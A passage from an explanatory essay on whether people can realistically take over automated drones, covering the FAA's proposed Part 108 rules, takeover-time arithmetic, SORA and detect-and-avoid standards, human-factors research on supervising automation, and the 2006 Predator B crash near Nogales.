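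The flight coordinator would be the person most directly involved in the flight. Coordinators would need at least five hours' experience on the drone's make and model in the previous 12 months. They could work no more than 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, and could oversee several drones if the manufacturer's instructions allowed it. A company would need a coordinator only if those instructions called for one. DroneXL concludes that a manufacturer could, with the FAA's approval, sell a drone that flies with no human monitoring it.

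The proposal would change who decides whether a person can intervene. Under Part 107, the remote pilot has to be able to answer that question on every flight. A manufacturer and an FAA reviewer could instead settle it for a whole model before the first one is sold.

Where there is a coordinator, the controls would have to follow a principle called simplified user interaction. DroneXL's extract from the preamble rules out "pilot-in-the-loop designs that rely on manual control", in which the coordinator uses rudder pedals, a stick, a yoke, a throttle or a hobbyist's joystick controller. The coordinator could use buttons, knobs and touchscreens, but only for simple commands such as changing airspeed, altitude or heading.

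The FAA already accepts broadly similar commands for automated flight under Part 107. The 2021 guidance lets the pilot choose between giving commands and flying manually, but the proposal would remove that choice. Under the FAA's automation framework, steering would become an autonomous task, which the person cannot perform, while altitude and heading could remain supervised.

A delivery drone that flies itself on every trip but comes with a joystick for emergencies does not obviously "rely on" manual control, so a manufacturer might say that the joystick falls outside the ban. But the sentence about buttons and touchscreens limits even those to simple commands, and it would be odd to allow a joystick that can do more.

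### The dispute over the human backstop

Industry groups and many operators read the proposal as a ban. According to the law firm DLA Piper's summary of the comments, *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025), they argued that the proposal would remove the "safety backstop of human intervention" and ground existing operations that depend on skilled pilots with direct control. They also complained that operators with Part 107 BVLOS waivers had no clear way to move to the new system.

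The first half of that objection goes too far for flights that have a coordinator. Those flights would lose hand steering but keep an override, since a coordinator who can change a drone's altitude, speed and heading can intervene. The FAA has accepted more limited means of intervening under Part 107.

Hand steering matters in some emergencies because every high-level command goes through the autopilot. If the autopilot has the drone's height wrong, it will use that wrong height to carry out a command such as "descend to 50 feet". A pilot with a joystick who can see the aircraft or its camera picture can ignore the faulty figure and fly by eye. Some work also needs hand steering in normal conditions. For example, an inspector who wants to look under a damaged bridge from an unplanned angle would find heading and altitude buttons clumsy.

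But hand-flying a distant drone is harder than it sounds. The pilot sees a delayed picture and sends delayed corrections, and a late correction can make a swerve worse. The FAA also doesn't currently test whether the pilots relied on as a backstop can fly. According to DroneXL, applicants for a Part 107 certificate take a knowledge test but no test of flying skill. The skilled pilots the commenters describe no doubt exist, but the certificate doesn't show that its holder is one of them.

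The objection is strongest for drones that need no coordinator at all. There the proposal might remove the joystick and the "descend" button together.

In the same passages, the FAA reasons from how drones have changed. It says Part 107 drones rely heavily on hand flying, and it tests their pilots' knowledge because most are hobbyists or individuals, who are less likely to know the rules. It expects drones under Part 108 to be heavier and more automated, so it would give most of a pilot's functions to the automation. It adds that the pilot's role "has and will continue to decrease", and that the industry has come to depend on technology partly because a drone has nobody on board to take charge.

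This is a fair description, since Wing's pilots already work without joysticks. But companies' reliance on automation does not show that the automation can cope without a person to back it up. In 2016 the FAA kept a human in charge because it lacked data on whether drones could detect other aircraft. The proposal would need that data or some other protection.

The FAA's answer is a set of technologies. Drones would generally need detect-and-avoid systems, which sense other aircraft and steer clear of them. Companies would also use strategic deconfliction, which means planning flights so that their routes don't clash, and conformance monitoring, which checks that each drone follows its plan. Most of the argument is about whether these technologies are good enough, and pilots of crewed aircraft think they are not.

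FLYING magazine's *Pilots Express Concerns With Part 108 Drone Proposal* reports that ALPA and the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) objected to weak detect-and-avoid requirements, lighter training for drone staff, and rules that would sometimes give drones priority over crewed aircraft. AOPA's *Aviators seek revisions to proposed drone rule* reports that the association worked with groups representing firefighting, agricultural and balloon pilots on a common set of changes, including simpler right-of-way rules and more open data.

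In *Part 108*, the helicopter trade association Vertical Aviation International makes a more detailed counterproposal. It asks that crewed aircraft always have right of way over drones and that every drone carry detect-and-avoid technology for avoiding them, with a proper definition of what that technology must do. It also wants the FAA to enforce a 400-foot ceiling on drone flights and to audit the companies that would supply traffic data to drone operators.

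These demands concern the drone's equipment and the traffic rules, and would not settle whether control requires steering by joystick. That seems reasonable from a helicopter pilot's point of view, because a coordinator's ability to steer by hand doesn't help the pilot unless the coordinator knows the helicopter is there.

The FAA could partly accommodate drone operators who want to keep manual flying by making simple commands the normal method and allowing a manual mode for staff who have passed a flying test. Manufacturers would have to build an extra control system and operators would have to provide some training, but staff would have a second way to control the aircraft if the automation failed. This would not solve the collision problem, so the FAA would still need to respond to the pilots' demands.

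It is hard to tell how widely people share either complaint. DLA Piper put the number of comments at more than 3,000, while the proposal's official record showed 1,025,014 in January 2026. Mass submissions may explain the gap. According to AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule*, the FAA said that more than half of the original comments concerned right of way. The agency took further comments until 11 February 2026, but only on right of way and electronic conspicuity, meaning devices that make an aircraft detectable by others. It did not ask again about simplified user interaction. It may have already received enough comments on that subject, and the omission does not indicate whether the joystick ban will survive.

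The final rule is late. Congress wanted a proposal by September 2024 and got it eleven months later. An executive order's timeline would then have put the final rule in the spring of 2026. The FAA Reauthorization Act sets a deadline of 7 December 2026. The rule went to the White House for review in July, and AVweb reported that it was still there as the deadline approached. AVweb also noted that a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

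The joystick ban and the coordinator's role remain proposals until the FAA publishes its final rule, and the agency has changed its drafts before. According to DroneXL, in an earlier rulemaking it dropped a plan for drones to identify themselves over a network.

### A helicopter near the drone

The differences between these texts are easier to see in an example. Suppose a drone is photographing a field from 300 feet on an automated plan while the remote pilot stands at the gate. A helicopter comes in low over the trees, heading for the strip the drone is about to photograph. Under Part 107, the drone must give way.

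Manual control is the most flexible response because the pilot can move the drone down, sideways or both, and change direction again if the helicopter turns. It is also the most demanding. The pilot has to judge two distances against an empty sky, and left and right on the stick are reversed if the drone's nose is pointing at the gate. The Part 107 guidance accepts manual control both in automated flight and when taking over from a beginner, but the Part 108 proposal would rule it out.

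The pilot could instead command the drone to descend. The autopilot flies it down while the pilot watches the helicopter, and the pilot can send a second command if the first was a mistake. A drone a few feet above the crop is unlikely to meet a helicopter that is passing through. The FAA accepts this command under Part 107, and would accept a change of altitude as one of the simple commands under Part 108.

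Safe mode gives a worse result. If the drone hovers, it stays at 300 feet in the helicopter's way. Returning home may be no better, because some drones climb to a preset height before they turn back. If a beginner had been flying, the hover would still count as "immediate, direct control" under the guidance. The pilot could meet the FAA's requirement for taking over while failing to give way to the helicopter. The guidance's list of commands for automated flight also omits hovering, although it includes orbiting, which has much the same effect here.

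The last resort is flight termination. If the pilot cuts the motors, the drone reaches the ground in a little over four seconds, or longer if air resistance slows it much. No other action clears the airspace as fast, but the pilot can no longer control the landing. That may be acceptable over the middle of a field, but it would not be over a road.

In 2016 the FAA described a flight termination system as something to use as a last resort, or when a hazard means the flight must stop at once. It decided not to require one on small drones because the equipment would cost money and probably need some form of certification, and because Part 107 already kept drones within a confined area. The FAA also thought that termination could be dangerous, since the drone might fall on somebody.

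Wing's 2025 waiver required termination systems, but the drones flew over areas closed to the public, where a falling drone was much less likely to hit anyone.

| Action | Effect near the helicopter | Part 107 guidance: taking over from a beginner | Part 107 guidance: automated flight | Part 108 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Moves the drone in any direction and can follow the helicopter's turns | Accepted | Accepted | Ruled out |
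| Command to descend | Takes the drone below the helicopter | Not among the examples, which are not exhaustive | Accepted | Accepted |
| Safe mode (hover) | Leaves the drone in the helicopter's path | Accepted | Not listed, though an orbit is | Not among the example commands |
| Flight termination | Clears the airspace in seconds, with no choice of landing place | Not among the examples | Not listed, and not required on the drone | Not among the example commands |

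The proposed Part 108 would not require anyone to be on site. According to a lawyer's summary, *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (Ray, 2026), a drone flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would normally have right of way over crewed aircraft. It would have to yield to aircraft that were broadcasting their position through ADS-B Out or an approved alternative, and to aircraft taking off or landing at an airport or heliport. It would also have to yield in the controlled airspace around busy airports and over the most densely populated areas.

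If the helicopter over the field is broadcasting, the drone has a signal to react to and must give way. Its detect-and-avoid system can move it, or a coordinator can see the alert and press the altitude button. If the helicopter is not broadcasting, its pilot must give way to the drone. DroneXL notes that most police and other government aircraft do not currently broadcast, so this could easily be a police helicopter searching for a missing person. The pilot would have to spot the drone by eye, because the proposal would forbid drones to transmit ADS-B Out. According to DLA Piper, pilots' groups called this a "one-way visibility gap" and added that drones might only partially detect crewed aircraft.

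DroneXL reports that drones flying within 50 feet of power lines, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines would need no detect-and-avoid system, on the assumption that no crewed aircraft are there. But some power companies inspect their lines by helicopter. A coordinator supervising a drone beside such a line would be able to change its altitude, and might well have no way of learning that a helicopter was nearby.

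## How quickly a takeover must be possible

Even if the coordinator beside the power line gets a warning about the helicopter, the altitude button will help only if enough seconds are left. Drone laws rarely specify a number of seconds. Legislators tend to write "immediately", as Canada did until 2025, or "at any time", or they leave time out altogether. Regulators of automated cars, by contrast, have set a figure of ten seconds for one kind of handover. For drones, the numbers are in technical standards and guidance, which operators and authorities use to decide whether a particular flight is safe enough.

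### Where the seconds go

Takeover time, from the event or alert to the moment the pilot's action takes effect, is a sum:

takeover time = detection + downlink delay + understanding and deciding + input + uplink delay + aircraft response

These are the steps of the windy-day override in Dallas. The command link is counted twice because the downlink brings the warning to the pilot and the uplink carries the command back. Aircraft response covers only the moment before the manoeuvre begins.

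Suppose a drone is flying at 25 metres per second (56 miles per hour) towards a crane 150 metres ahead. The times below are illustrative.

| Step | Illustrative time |
|---|---|
| Detection | 0.5 s |
| Downlink delay | 0.25 s |
| Understanding and deciding | 3.0 s |
| Input (a "stop" command) | 0.5 s |
| Uplink delay | 0.25 s |
| Aircraft response | 0.25 s |
| Takeover time | 4.75 s |

A takeover time of 4.75 seconds is too long for a drone flying at 25 m/s when the crane is six seconds, or 150 metres, away, because the drone also needs room to brake. It flies 118.75 metres during the takeover. Braking to a stop at 5 m/s² would take another 62.5 metres (the speed squared, divided by twice the deceleration), for a total of 181.25 metres. The drone would therefore hit the crane at about 18 m/s while still braking.

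The takeover must therefore be complete while the drone still has room to stop. Braking takes 62.5 metres, which leaves 87.5 metres, or 3.5 seconds of flight, for everything before it. If the pilot decides 1.5 seconds sooner, the takeover time falls to 3.25 seconds. The drone then flies 81.25 metres before braking and stops 6.25 metres short of the crane.

Even if a better radio removed both link delays, the takeover would take 4.25 seconds and the drone would still hit the crane. Flying more slowly would have prevented the collision. At 20 m/s, the original, slower pilot stops the drone with 15 metres to spare, because the drone covers less ground while the pilot thinks and needs less room to brake. Spotting the crane from farther away would also have worked, since every extra 25 metres of warning gives the pilot another second.

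Whether three seconds is "immediate" enough depends on the speed, the distance and what the drone can do. This may be one reason legislators avoid numbers, although it is possible to set a number for a particular kind of hazard, and technical guidance contains several.

### The figures in SORA

An operator who wants an authorisation in the EU's specific category can assess the risk with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, a group of experts from national aviation authorities. In Annex D, which covers avoiding crewed aircraft during the flight, JARUS (2019) splits avoidance into five functions: detect, decide, command, execute, and a feedback loop that keeps the pilot's traffic picture up to date. These roughly correspond to the parts of the time budget.

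The demands depend on the air risk class (ARC), a grade for how likely the drone is to meet a crewed aircraft. ARC-a, the lowest, has no requirement. For ARC-d, the highest, JARUS points to industry standards for detect-and-avoid systems. The two middle classes have their own figures:

| Function | ARC-b | ARC-c |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | About 50% of the aircraft in the detection volume | About 90% |
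| Decide | A written scheme, with no time limit | The pilot can decide within 5 seconds of the indication |
| Command | At most 5 seconds from the pilot's command until the aircraft executes it | At most 3 seconds |
| Execute | Descend to a safe height, such as 60 feet, in under a minute | Suggested minimums include 50 knots and a turn of 3 degrees per second |
| Feedback | For a 3-nautical-mile alert threshold, updates every 5 seconds and a delay of 10 seconds are adequate | Suggested updates at least every 3 seconds |

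The "detection volume" is the space in which the operator must detect a crewed aircraft for the drone to get out of its way. Its size depends on how fast the two aircraft close on each other, how long the pilot takes to command the manoeuvre, how long the system takes to respond and how manoeuvrable the drone is. This reverses the crane calculation, because the operator starts with how quickly the pilot and drone can react and works out how far away the crewed aircraft must be when it is detected.

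The ARC-b figures leave less margin than they seem to. Suppose a light aircraft crosses the 3-mile threshold just after a position update. The next update may be 5 seconds away and take 10 seconds to reach the screen. If the pilot then takes 5 seconds to decide (JARUS sets no limit for this class), the link takes 5 and the descent takes the full minute, the whole sequence lasts 85 seconds. In that time, an aircraft flying at 120 knots covers about 2.8 of the 3 miles. At 150 knots it would pass overhead about 13 seconds before the drone finished descending. The descent would usually be shorter, since going from 400 feet to 60 feet at 500 feet per minute takes about 41 seconds. But an operator could use every allowance in full and still meet the figures.

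In ARC-c, a fresh update, a decision and a command may together take 11 seconds. In that time, a 50-knot drone and a 120-knot aeroplane meeting head-on close by about 960 metres, before the drone starts to turn.

These numbers are for aeroplanes and helicopters that somebody can track from miles away. A pilot who takes five seconds to decide, over a link that adds three, needs eight seconds, but the drone in the example hits the crane after six. An operator who meets every figure in Annex D still needs some other protection against obstacles, such as a carefully surveyed route or sensors that stop the drone automatically.

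JARUS also leaves a small gap between its two time limits. The five seconds end when the pilot decides, and the three seconds start when the pilot "gives the command". Neither limit clearly includes the time in between, when the pilot has to pick one drone out of ten on a screen and find the right button. The five-second criterion doesn't require anyone to time a pilot either. The operator has to provide an assessment of the interface factors that might delay a decision, and could do this on paper, without measuring anything.

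The examples for ARC-b suggest that operators can easily save time by deciding in advance how to respond to traffic. An operator might write down that the drone will descend rapidly whenever traffic crosses the alert boundary below 1,000 feet. An observer who sees the traffic calls "DESCEND!" three times, and the pilot does not have to decide how to respond.

JARUS writes that the link delay "must not exceed" five or three seconds, but it describes the document as guidance containing objectives and no prescriptive requirements. Each class also has a target "risk ratio", which is the chance of a collision with the avoidance system divided by the chance without it. The ratio may be at most 0.66 in ARC-b, 0.33 in ARC-c and 0.1 in ARC-d, and these targets take precedence over the figures for each function, such as link delay. An operator with a four-second link in ARC-c could in principle argue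 that the system as a whole still meets the ratio, though persuading the authority might be harder than buying a better link.

The limits in seconds do not apply when the pilot or an observer can see the drone. JARUS generally considers visual line of sight sufficient for avoiding traffic and asks for a documented scheme for doing so.

### Which edition applies

The Annex D figures date from January 2019. With EASA's *AMC and GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), the EU adopted SORA 2.5 as an accepted way to comply with its drone rules. That amendment keeps the five functions and refers to Annex D for them. It revises Annexes B and E but not Annex D, so the 2019 figures appear to stand. The Polish aviation authority's form for applicants, ULC's *Operacje BVLOS, Arc-b*, repeats the requirement to detect about 50% of aircraft and refers to Annex D in EASA's consolidated rules.

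The 2025 text also lets operators get credit for equipment, such as a parachute, that softens a crash and so protects people on the ground. A person may trigger it at the medium level of robustness, but the trigger must be automatic at the high level. EASA explains that automation may be necessary "when reaction time is critical" or when the operator cannot tell that the parachute is needed. A drone that falls from 300 feet, like the one over the field, can hit the ground in little more than four seconds, when a pilot who met the five-second standard for avoiding aircraft might still be deciding what to do.

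EASA also says that the evaluation of the pilot's interface must consider how well emergency procedures work, including their "expected potential latencies" (delays), but only for the riskiest flights that SORA covers.

By contrast, the UK's consultation draft of its own SORA, CAA's *CAP 3017* (2024), gives no times in seconds in its annex on avoiding traffic. The annex lists measures an operator can take, such as monitoring aviation radio, watching local traffic on an electronic receiver and fitting anti-collision lights, and leaves detect-and-avoid performance to a separate policy. The version in force, CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment*, has an amendment dated 1 October 2026, so operators should take the present requirements from it and not from the draft.

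### Alerts in detect-and-avoid systems

The US standards organisation RTCA publishes the main American standard for the systems that JARUS refers to in its highest class, *Minimum Operational Performance Standards (MOPS) for Detect and Avoid (DAA) Systems* (2022), better known as DO-365C. Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA updates UAS DAA safety standards* reports that RTCA has since issued an update called Change 1.

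The standard is designed for drones that fly under instrument flight rules, usually in contact with air traffic control, with a remote pilot managing them. That description fits a large aircraft crossing controlled airspace much better than a small delivery drone at 200 feet.

The system is meant to keep the drone "well clear" of other traffic, which means outside a margin much larger than the distance at which aircraft collide. In simulations that US researchers ran while the standard was being developed, that margin was 0.66 nautical miles horizontally and 450 feet vertically, with an added allowance for fast-closing traffic. In one version, the pilot got a corrective alert when the software predicted a loss of the margin within 75 seconds, and a more urgent warning when it predicted one within 25 seconds. Both times are measured to the loss of the margin, so a pilot who reacts too late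 to preserve it has usually not yet collided with anything.

The pilot has several steps to complete in those seconds. *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems* (Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure for ACAS Xu, a standard detect-and-avoid system. The screen shows bands of headings to avoid. The pilot judges whether to act and which way to turn, and then asks air traffic control for permission, unless the conflict is too urgent or no controller is involved. Talking to the controller uses some of the available time, and neither the pilot nor the drone's manufacturer has much influence over how long it takes.

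Long distances between aircraft can give a pilot enough time to take over. In one encounter that Stroeve and colleagues simulated, two drones flew at 120 knots on crossing paths at 8,000 feet, and the ACAS Xu guidance led to the first turn about 100 seconds before they would have collided. In the crane example, the pilot had six seconds. People sometimes disagree about whether a human can realistically override a drone because they have very different amounts of time in mind, and both sides can be right.

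### The share of the command link

A command link adds delay in both directions. Engineers limit it with a standard measure called the "transaction expiry time", the longest that an exchange over the link may take before the sender should stop waiting and fall back on another procedure. It is one of the measures that make up required link performance, along with availability (whether the link is there when the pilot needs it), continuity (whether an exchange, once started, completes) and integrity (whether the message arrives unaltered).

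The international rules on command links, in ICAO's *Annex 10 Volume VI*, date from March 2021 but became applicable only on 26 November 2026. States put these rules into their own law, as Sierra Leone's aviation authority (SLCAA) did in 2024. Its *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link* defines the "lost C2 Link decision time" as, roughly, the longest that a link may be too poor for the pilot to manage the flight safely before everyone has to treat it as lost. The definition gives no number because the right one depends on the airspace and the operation.

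For numbers, designers can turn to RTCA's link standard, DO-377, now in edition B. According to AURA's *Why RTCA DO 377 Compliance is Essential to AAM*, DO-377B covers latency, availability, continuity and integrity for every phase of flight and type of airspace. AURA sells command-link networks, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the standard as essential.

Smaller operators are less keen. CAA's *C2 Link Policy Concept* (2026) reports the results of a consultation on command links, held between September 2025 and January 2026, for flights in the three lowest of SORA's six assurance levels. The CAA asked whether to adopt a 2016 JARUS framework for required link performance. Only twelve responses came in, but they included drone makers, operators and telecoms companies, so the arguments deserve more weight than the number of replies.

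The most detailed objection was that JARUS had based the framework on the needs of air traffic control communications, which is excessive for a low-risk drone that never deals with a controller. Strict limits might also be impossible to meet over public mobile networks, where delays vary with the number of users and how the provider manages traffic. This respondent wanted the drone's designer to specify the link performance needed for safe flight, and wanted the authority to check the drone against that specification. Another respondent, writing about technical standards more generally, preferred having no standard to having the wrong one.

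The CAA largely agreed. It will tell operators to treat the JARUS document as a framework and apply it in proportion to the risk. It still expects them to keep records, from their own logs or the network provider, showing whether the link met its design requirements, including those for latency.

The time budget gives the CAA some reason not to set a single legal figure. A drone that avoids other aircraft by itself can tolerate a slow link, but one that depends on its pilot cannot, so a single figure would be too strict for the first and too lax for the second. The drawback is that designers choose the figure their own designs must meet. A designer who wrongly assumes that the pilot will be alert will allow too much time for network delay, and an inspector who checks only the link records will not find the mistake. Mobile networks add a further difficulty, because a link with an average delay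 of 0.2 seconds may occasionally take three seconds, possibly just when the pilot needs it.

### What airliner certification assumed about pilots

Crewed aviation has used specific figures for human reaction times for decades. To certify an airliner's autopilot, test pilots deliberately make it fail in flight, for example by having it pitch the nose down. Under FAA guidance, they wait until an ordinary pilot would recognise the problem, then wait another three seconds in cruise, or one second on approach, where a pilot is already paying close attention, before they recover. The failure is acceptable if the aircraft stays within safe limits throughout.

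The time limit is similar for collision avoidance in airliners. When the onboard system, TCAS, instructs the crew to climb or descend, they have five seconds to comply.

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes cast doubt on the assumption behind such numbers. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which could move the horizontal tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. A faulty reading from a single sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both crews struggled to control the aircraft as MCAS activated repeatedly, but both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

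Boeing's safety assessment relied on the crew to respond to an unwanted movement of the tail. Federal guidance assumed that pilots would do so within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board had identified a likely reason in 2019. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the sensor fault that would cause it. In the real flights, the fault also shook the control column and triggered airspeed and altitude warnings, so the crews had to sort through several problems to identify the fatal one. The board recommended that manufacturers account for all the alerts a failure would produce when they estimate how pilots will respond.

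The same argument applies directly to drones. A drone that loses its satellite signal may drift, cross its geofence and trigger a traffic alert within a few seconds. A pilot might meet the five-second figure in Annex D for any one of these alone but take far longer to work out that all three have the same cause.

The MAX returned to service in the United States after the FAA required changes in November 2020. Boeing's new software compares two sensors, pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and never moves the tail so far that the pilots cannot hold the nose up with the control column. The changes also included new training. The FAA solved the problem by making the outcome depend much less on how fast the crew reacted, not by writing a more realistic reaction time into the assessment.

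### How long remote pilots take

The best-known figure for how quickly remote pilots respond comes from a simulation with an early version of ACAS Xu. Stroeve and colleagues report that pilots took about 17 seconds on average to respond to guidance on staying well clear, including the time to coordinate with air traffic control. In some encounters, the drone still ended up inside the margin because the pilot turned back towards the planned route too soon or chose a poor manoeuvre, or because the conversation with the controller took too long.

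An average response time of 17 seconds fits easily into a 75-second alert, but it leaves only eight seconds of a 25-second warning, enough for a drone turning at 3 degrees per second to turn just 24 degrees. Pilots may skip the call to the controller in an urgent case, which would save time. But some responses were slower than the average, and a safety margin has to cover those too.

Remote pilots can react much faster when they have less to decide. US researchers put six active drone pilots and four commercial pilots through simulated encounters in which a late traffic conflict led the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, to issue an instruction to climb or descend. The pilots complied at a high rate and responded within the five seconds allowed to crews on board. They did not have to choose a heading or consult a controller first. In another simulation, active-duty drone pilots faced intruders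 that their radar picked up only 3.5 nautical miles away. They sent their response to caution-level alerts more than five seconds sooner than pilots had in an earlier round of tests, perhaps because they could see that the situation was urgent, and lost their safety margin from other aircraft no more often.

If pilots spend much of the delay deciding, a better display might shorten it. Stroeve and colleagues compared the ACAS Xu bands, which show the pilot which headings to avoid, with a newer system that proposes a complete route around the traffic. They showed videos of both to nine professional remote pilots online. Eight preferred the route and the ninth had no preference. The pilots also rated the route guidance higher for competence and trust, and felt less at risk with it.

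The experiment did not measure reaction times, though. The pilots watched videos and answered questions. The simulated pilot in the videos responded to every alert in one second, a delay the researchers chose so that viewers could easily connect the guidance with the turn. The route guidance may well save several seconds, but confirming that would take a test in which real pilots have to act.

Engineers test detect-and-avoid systems in very large numbers of simulated encounters, too many to use a human pilot in each, so they simulate the pilot as well. *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023) describes a model of a remote pilot whose awareness, decisions, delays and strength of response can all vary. In simulations of crewed aircraft, differences between pilots have mattered more than the difference between TCAS and its successor. A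 manufacturer can therefore make a detect-and-avoid system look better without improving it, by assuming a quick and sensible pilot.

Takeovers in real operations probably take even longer than the measured times. In one of the US simulations, pilots flying a simulated Reaper, a large military drone, met 15 scripted conflicts in each 45-minute session, so they knew to expect more. A pilot supervising parcel deliveries may go for weeks without one.

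Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center planned their BVLOS flights so that safety would not depend on a pilot reacting quickly. *Safety Case for Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems (sUAS)* (Coldsnow, Glaab and colleagues, 2023) assigns each drone its own pilot, while separate staff watch the radar and the traffic display and pass on warnings. Relaying a warning takes time, so the team allowed for the delay by keeping the drones at or below 400 feet while crewed aircraft stay at 900 feet or higher. If an aircraft still comes too close, software on the drone can steer it away automatically, as a backup "should human intervention fail".

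## Whether the supervising person can take over in practice

Extra seconds help only if the pilot understands what the drone is doing, knows which control will change it, and is free to act. All of this is harder when supervising than when flying, because a supervisor spends most of the time watching software do the job correctly.

### Watching for hours

Human-factors researchers use the term *situation awareness* for a person's grasp of what is going on. The engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: noticing the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and foreseeing what will happen next. A remote pilot might notice that a drone's ground speed has dropped, understand that it has met a headwind, and foresee that the battery will not last the trip home. Someone who steers by hand picks up much of this from steering, but a supervisor has to look for it on a screen,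 usually without any sign that there is something to find.

In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (2013), Mary Cummings and colleagues had participants spend four hours supervising a simulated group of unmanned vehicles that mostly managed themselves. The system needed a human input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the condition. Participants were distracted almost half the time, and their ability to keep their attention on the task declined over the session.

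Four of the top five performers, however, were distracted for more than a third of the session. The runner-up, who scored only 1% below the winner, looked away regularly but checked back often enough to help the software when needed. So a supervisor does not have to watch the screen constantly for four hours. But this strategy worked in a simulation where requests for input came at a fairly steady rate. A sudden fault while the pilot is looking away would be harder to handle, and the proposed Part 108 would let flight coordinators work shifts of up to 14 hours.

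One remedy is to give the supervisor more to do. In July 2025, a panel of regulators from five aviation authorities discussed this at NASA's Langley Research Center, during a meeting of a working group on flying many drones with few people. According to Aptima's *m:N Working Group Meeting Summary* (2025), the panel observed that people who supervise highly automated aircraft need regular tasks to maintain situation awareness, and that this affects how many aircraft each person should supervise. A pilot supervising one delivery drone that never requires action may be less prepared for an emergency than a pilot supervising five.

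### Trusting the software too much

A pilot may look at the screen without checking whether the information on it is correct. Over-trust means relying on automation more than its record justifies, and it usually shows when a pilot doesn't compare the software's output with any other source.

*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, describes an experiment in which volunteers did several cockpit-like tasks at once on a computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software watched the engine gauges and corrected faults, and they had to step in when the software missed one. Participants whose software had constant reliability caught about 33% of its failures, against 82% for those whose software switched between high and low reliability. When volunteers had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly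 all the failures, so they were able to see and recognize them. With other tasks competing for their attention, they had stopped attending to one that the software seemed to be handling.

Professional pilots also rely too much on automation. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly simulated flights with planted failures that they could detect only by checking other instruments. The pilots missed a little over half of the failures. When a false message reported an engine fire, most of them shut the engine down even though its other readings were normal.

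The more reliable a drone's software is, the less reason the pilot has to check it and the less practice the pilot gets at catching its mistakes. This is awkward for anyone who justifies a highly automated drone by pointing to the human supervising it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued more generally in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate what they can and leave people to handle the rest, which tends to be the difficult part.

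### Losing track of the mode

Mode confusion happens when a person believes the software is in one mode but it is in another, so an action that would be right in the first mode has the wrong effect. On a drone, "return home" may mean flying straight back or climbing first, depending on a setting that somebody chose weeks earlier. Pushing a stick forward may tilt the aircraft in one mode and set its speed in another.

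Airline pilots lose track of which mode the automation is in, even though the cockpit displays it prominently. For a 2007 study, *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens recorded the eye movements of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic readings such as speed and height far more than at the indicators showing what the automation was set to do. They often failed to confirm that a mode they had selected had engaged, or to notice when the software changed mode by itself. Some looked at the mode display but did not work out from it what the aircraft would do next.

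A remote pilot probably has a harder time than these crews, because the pilot can't feel the aircraft tilt or change pitch when the mode changes. A pilot supervising ten drones also has ten modes to remember.

### Losing the ability to fly by hand

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Stephen Casner and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even in pilots who said they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the mental tasks of flying, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed.

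If that result carries over to drones, an occasional hour of joystick practice would train the part of the skill that lasts best. It would be more useful to freeze the map and have the pilot say where the drone is. Banning joysticks, as Part 108 would, may also remove less of the problem than it seems to, because a coordinator who only presses "descend" still has to know where the drone is and what is underneath it.

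Unlike airline pilots, who learned to fly by hand before they became supervisors, many remote pilots never learned, so they have no manual flying skill to retain.

### The crash near Nogales

The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a takeover that turned a minor fault into a crash. On 25 April 2006 a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft, crashed in the desert near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. US Customs and Border Protection owned the aircraft and used it to watch the Mexican border at night. The manufacturer, General Atomics, supplied the pilots.

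The ground control station at Sierra Vista had two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent ran the camera from the second. Either console could fly the aircraft, and a lever on each had a different function depending on whether the console was controlling the aircraft or the camera. The agent normally left the lever in the middle position, which locked the camera's iris, but on the console flying the aircraft that position cut off fuel to the engine.

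Shortly after the pilot took over at 3 a.m. for a second spell at the controls, the first console's lower screen went blank. When it came back, its data had frozen. The pilot decided to move control to the second console. The checklist required a pilot in each seat and required the pilot to match the second console's levers to the first's before switching. The pilot, who told investigators of being in a hurry, did neither. The recordings give the rest to the second:

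| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 3:32:58 | The lever is in the stop position |
| 3:33:01 | A warning of engine failure appears on the pilot's display |
| 3:33:15 | The camera picture is lost |
| 3:35:03 | The console stops receiving any data |

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The station displayed the warning and sounded an alarm, but it used the same tone for every warning. The avionics technician heard the alarm and assumed the satellite link had dropped. Pushing the lever forward would have reopened the fuel valve and allowed the engine to restart automatically.

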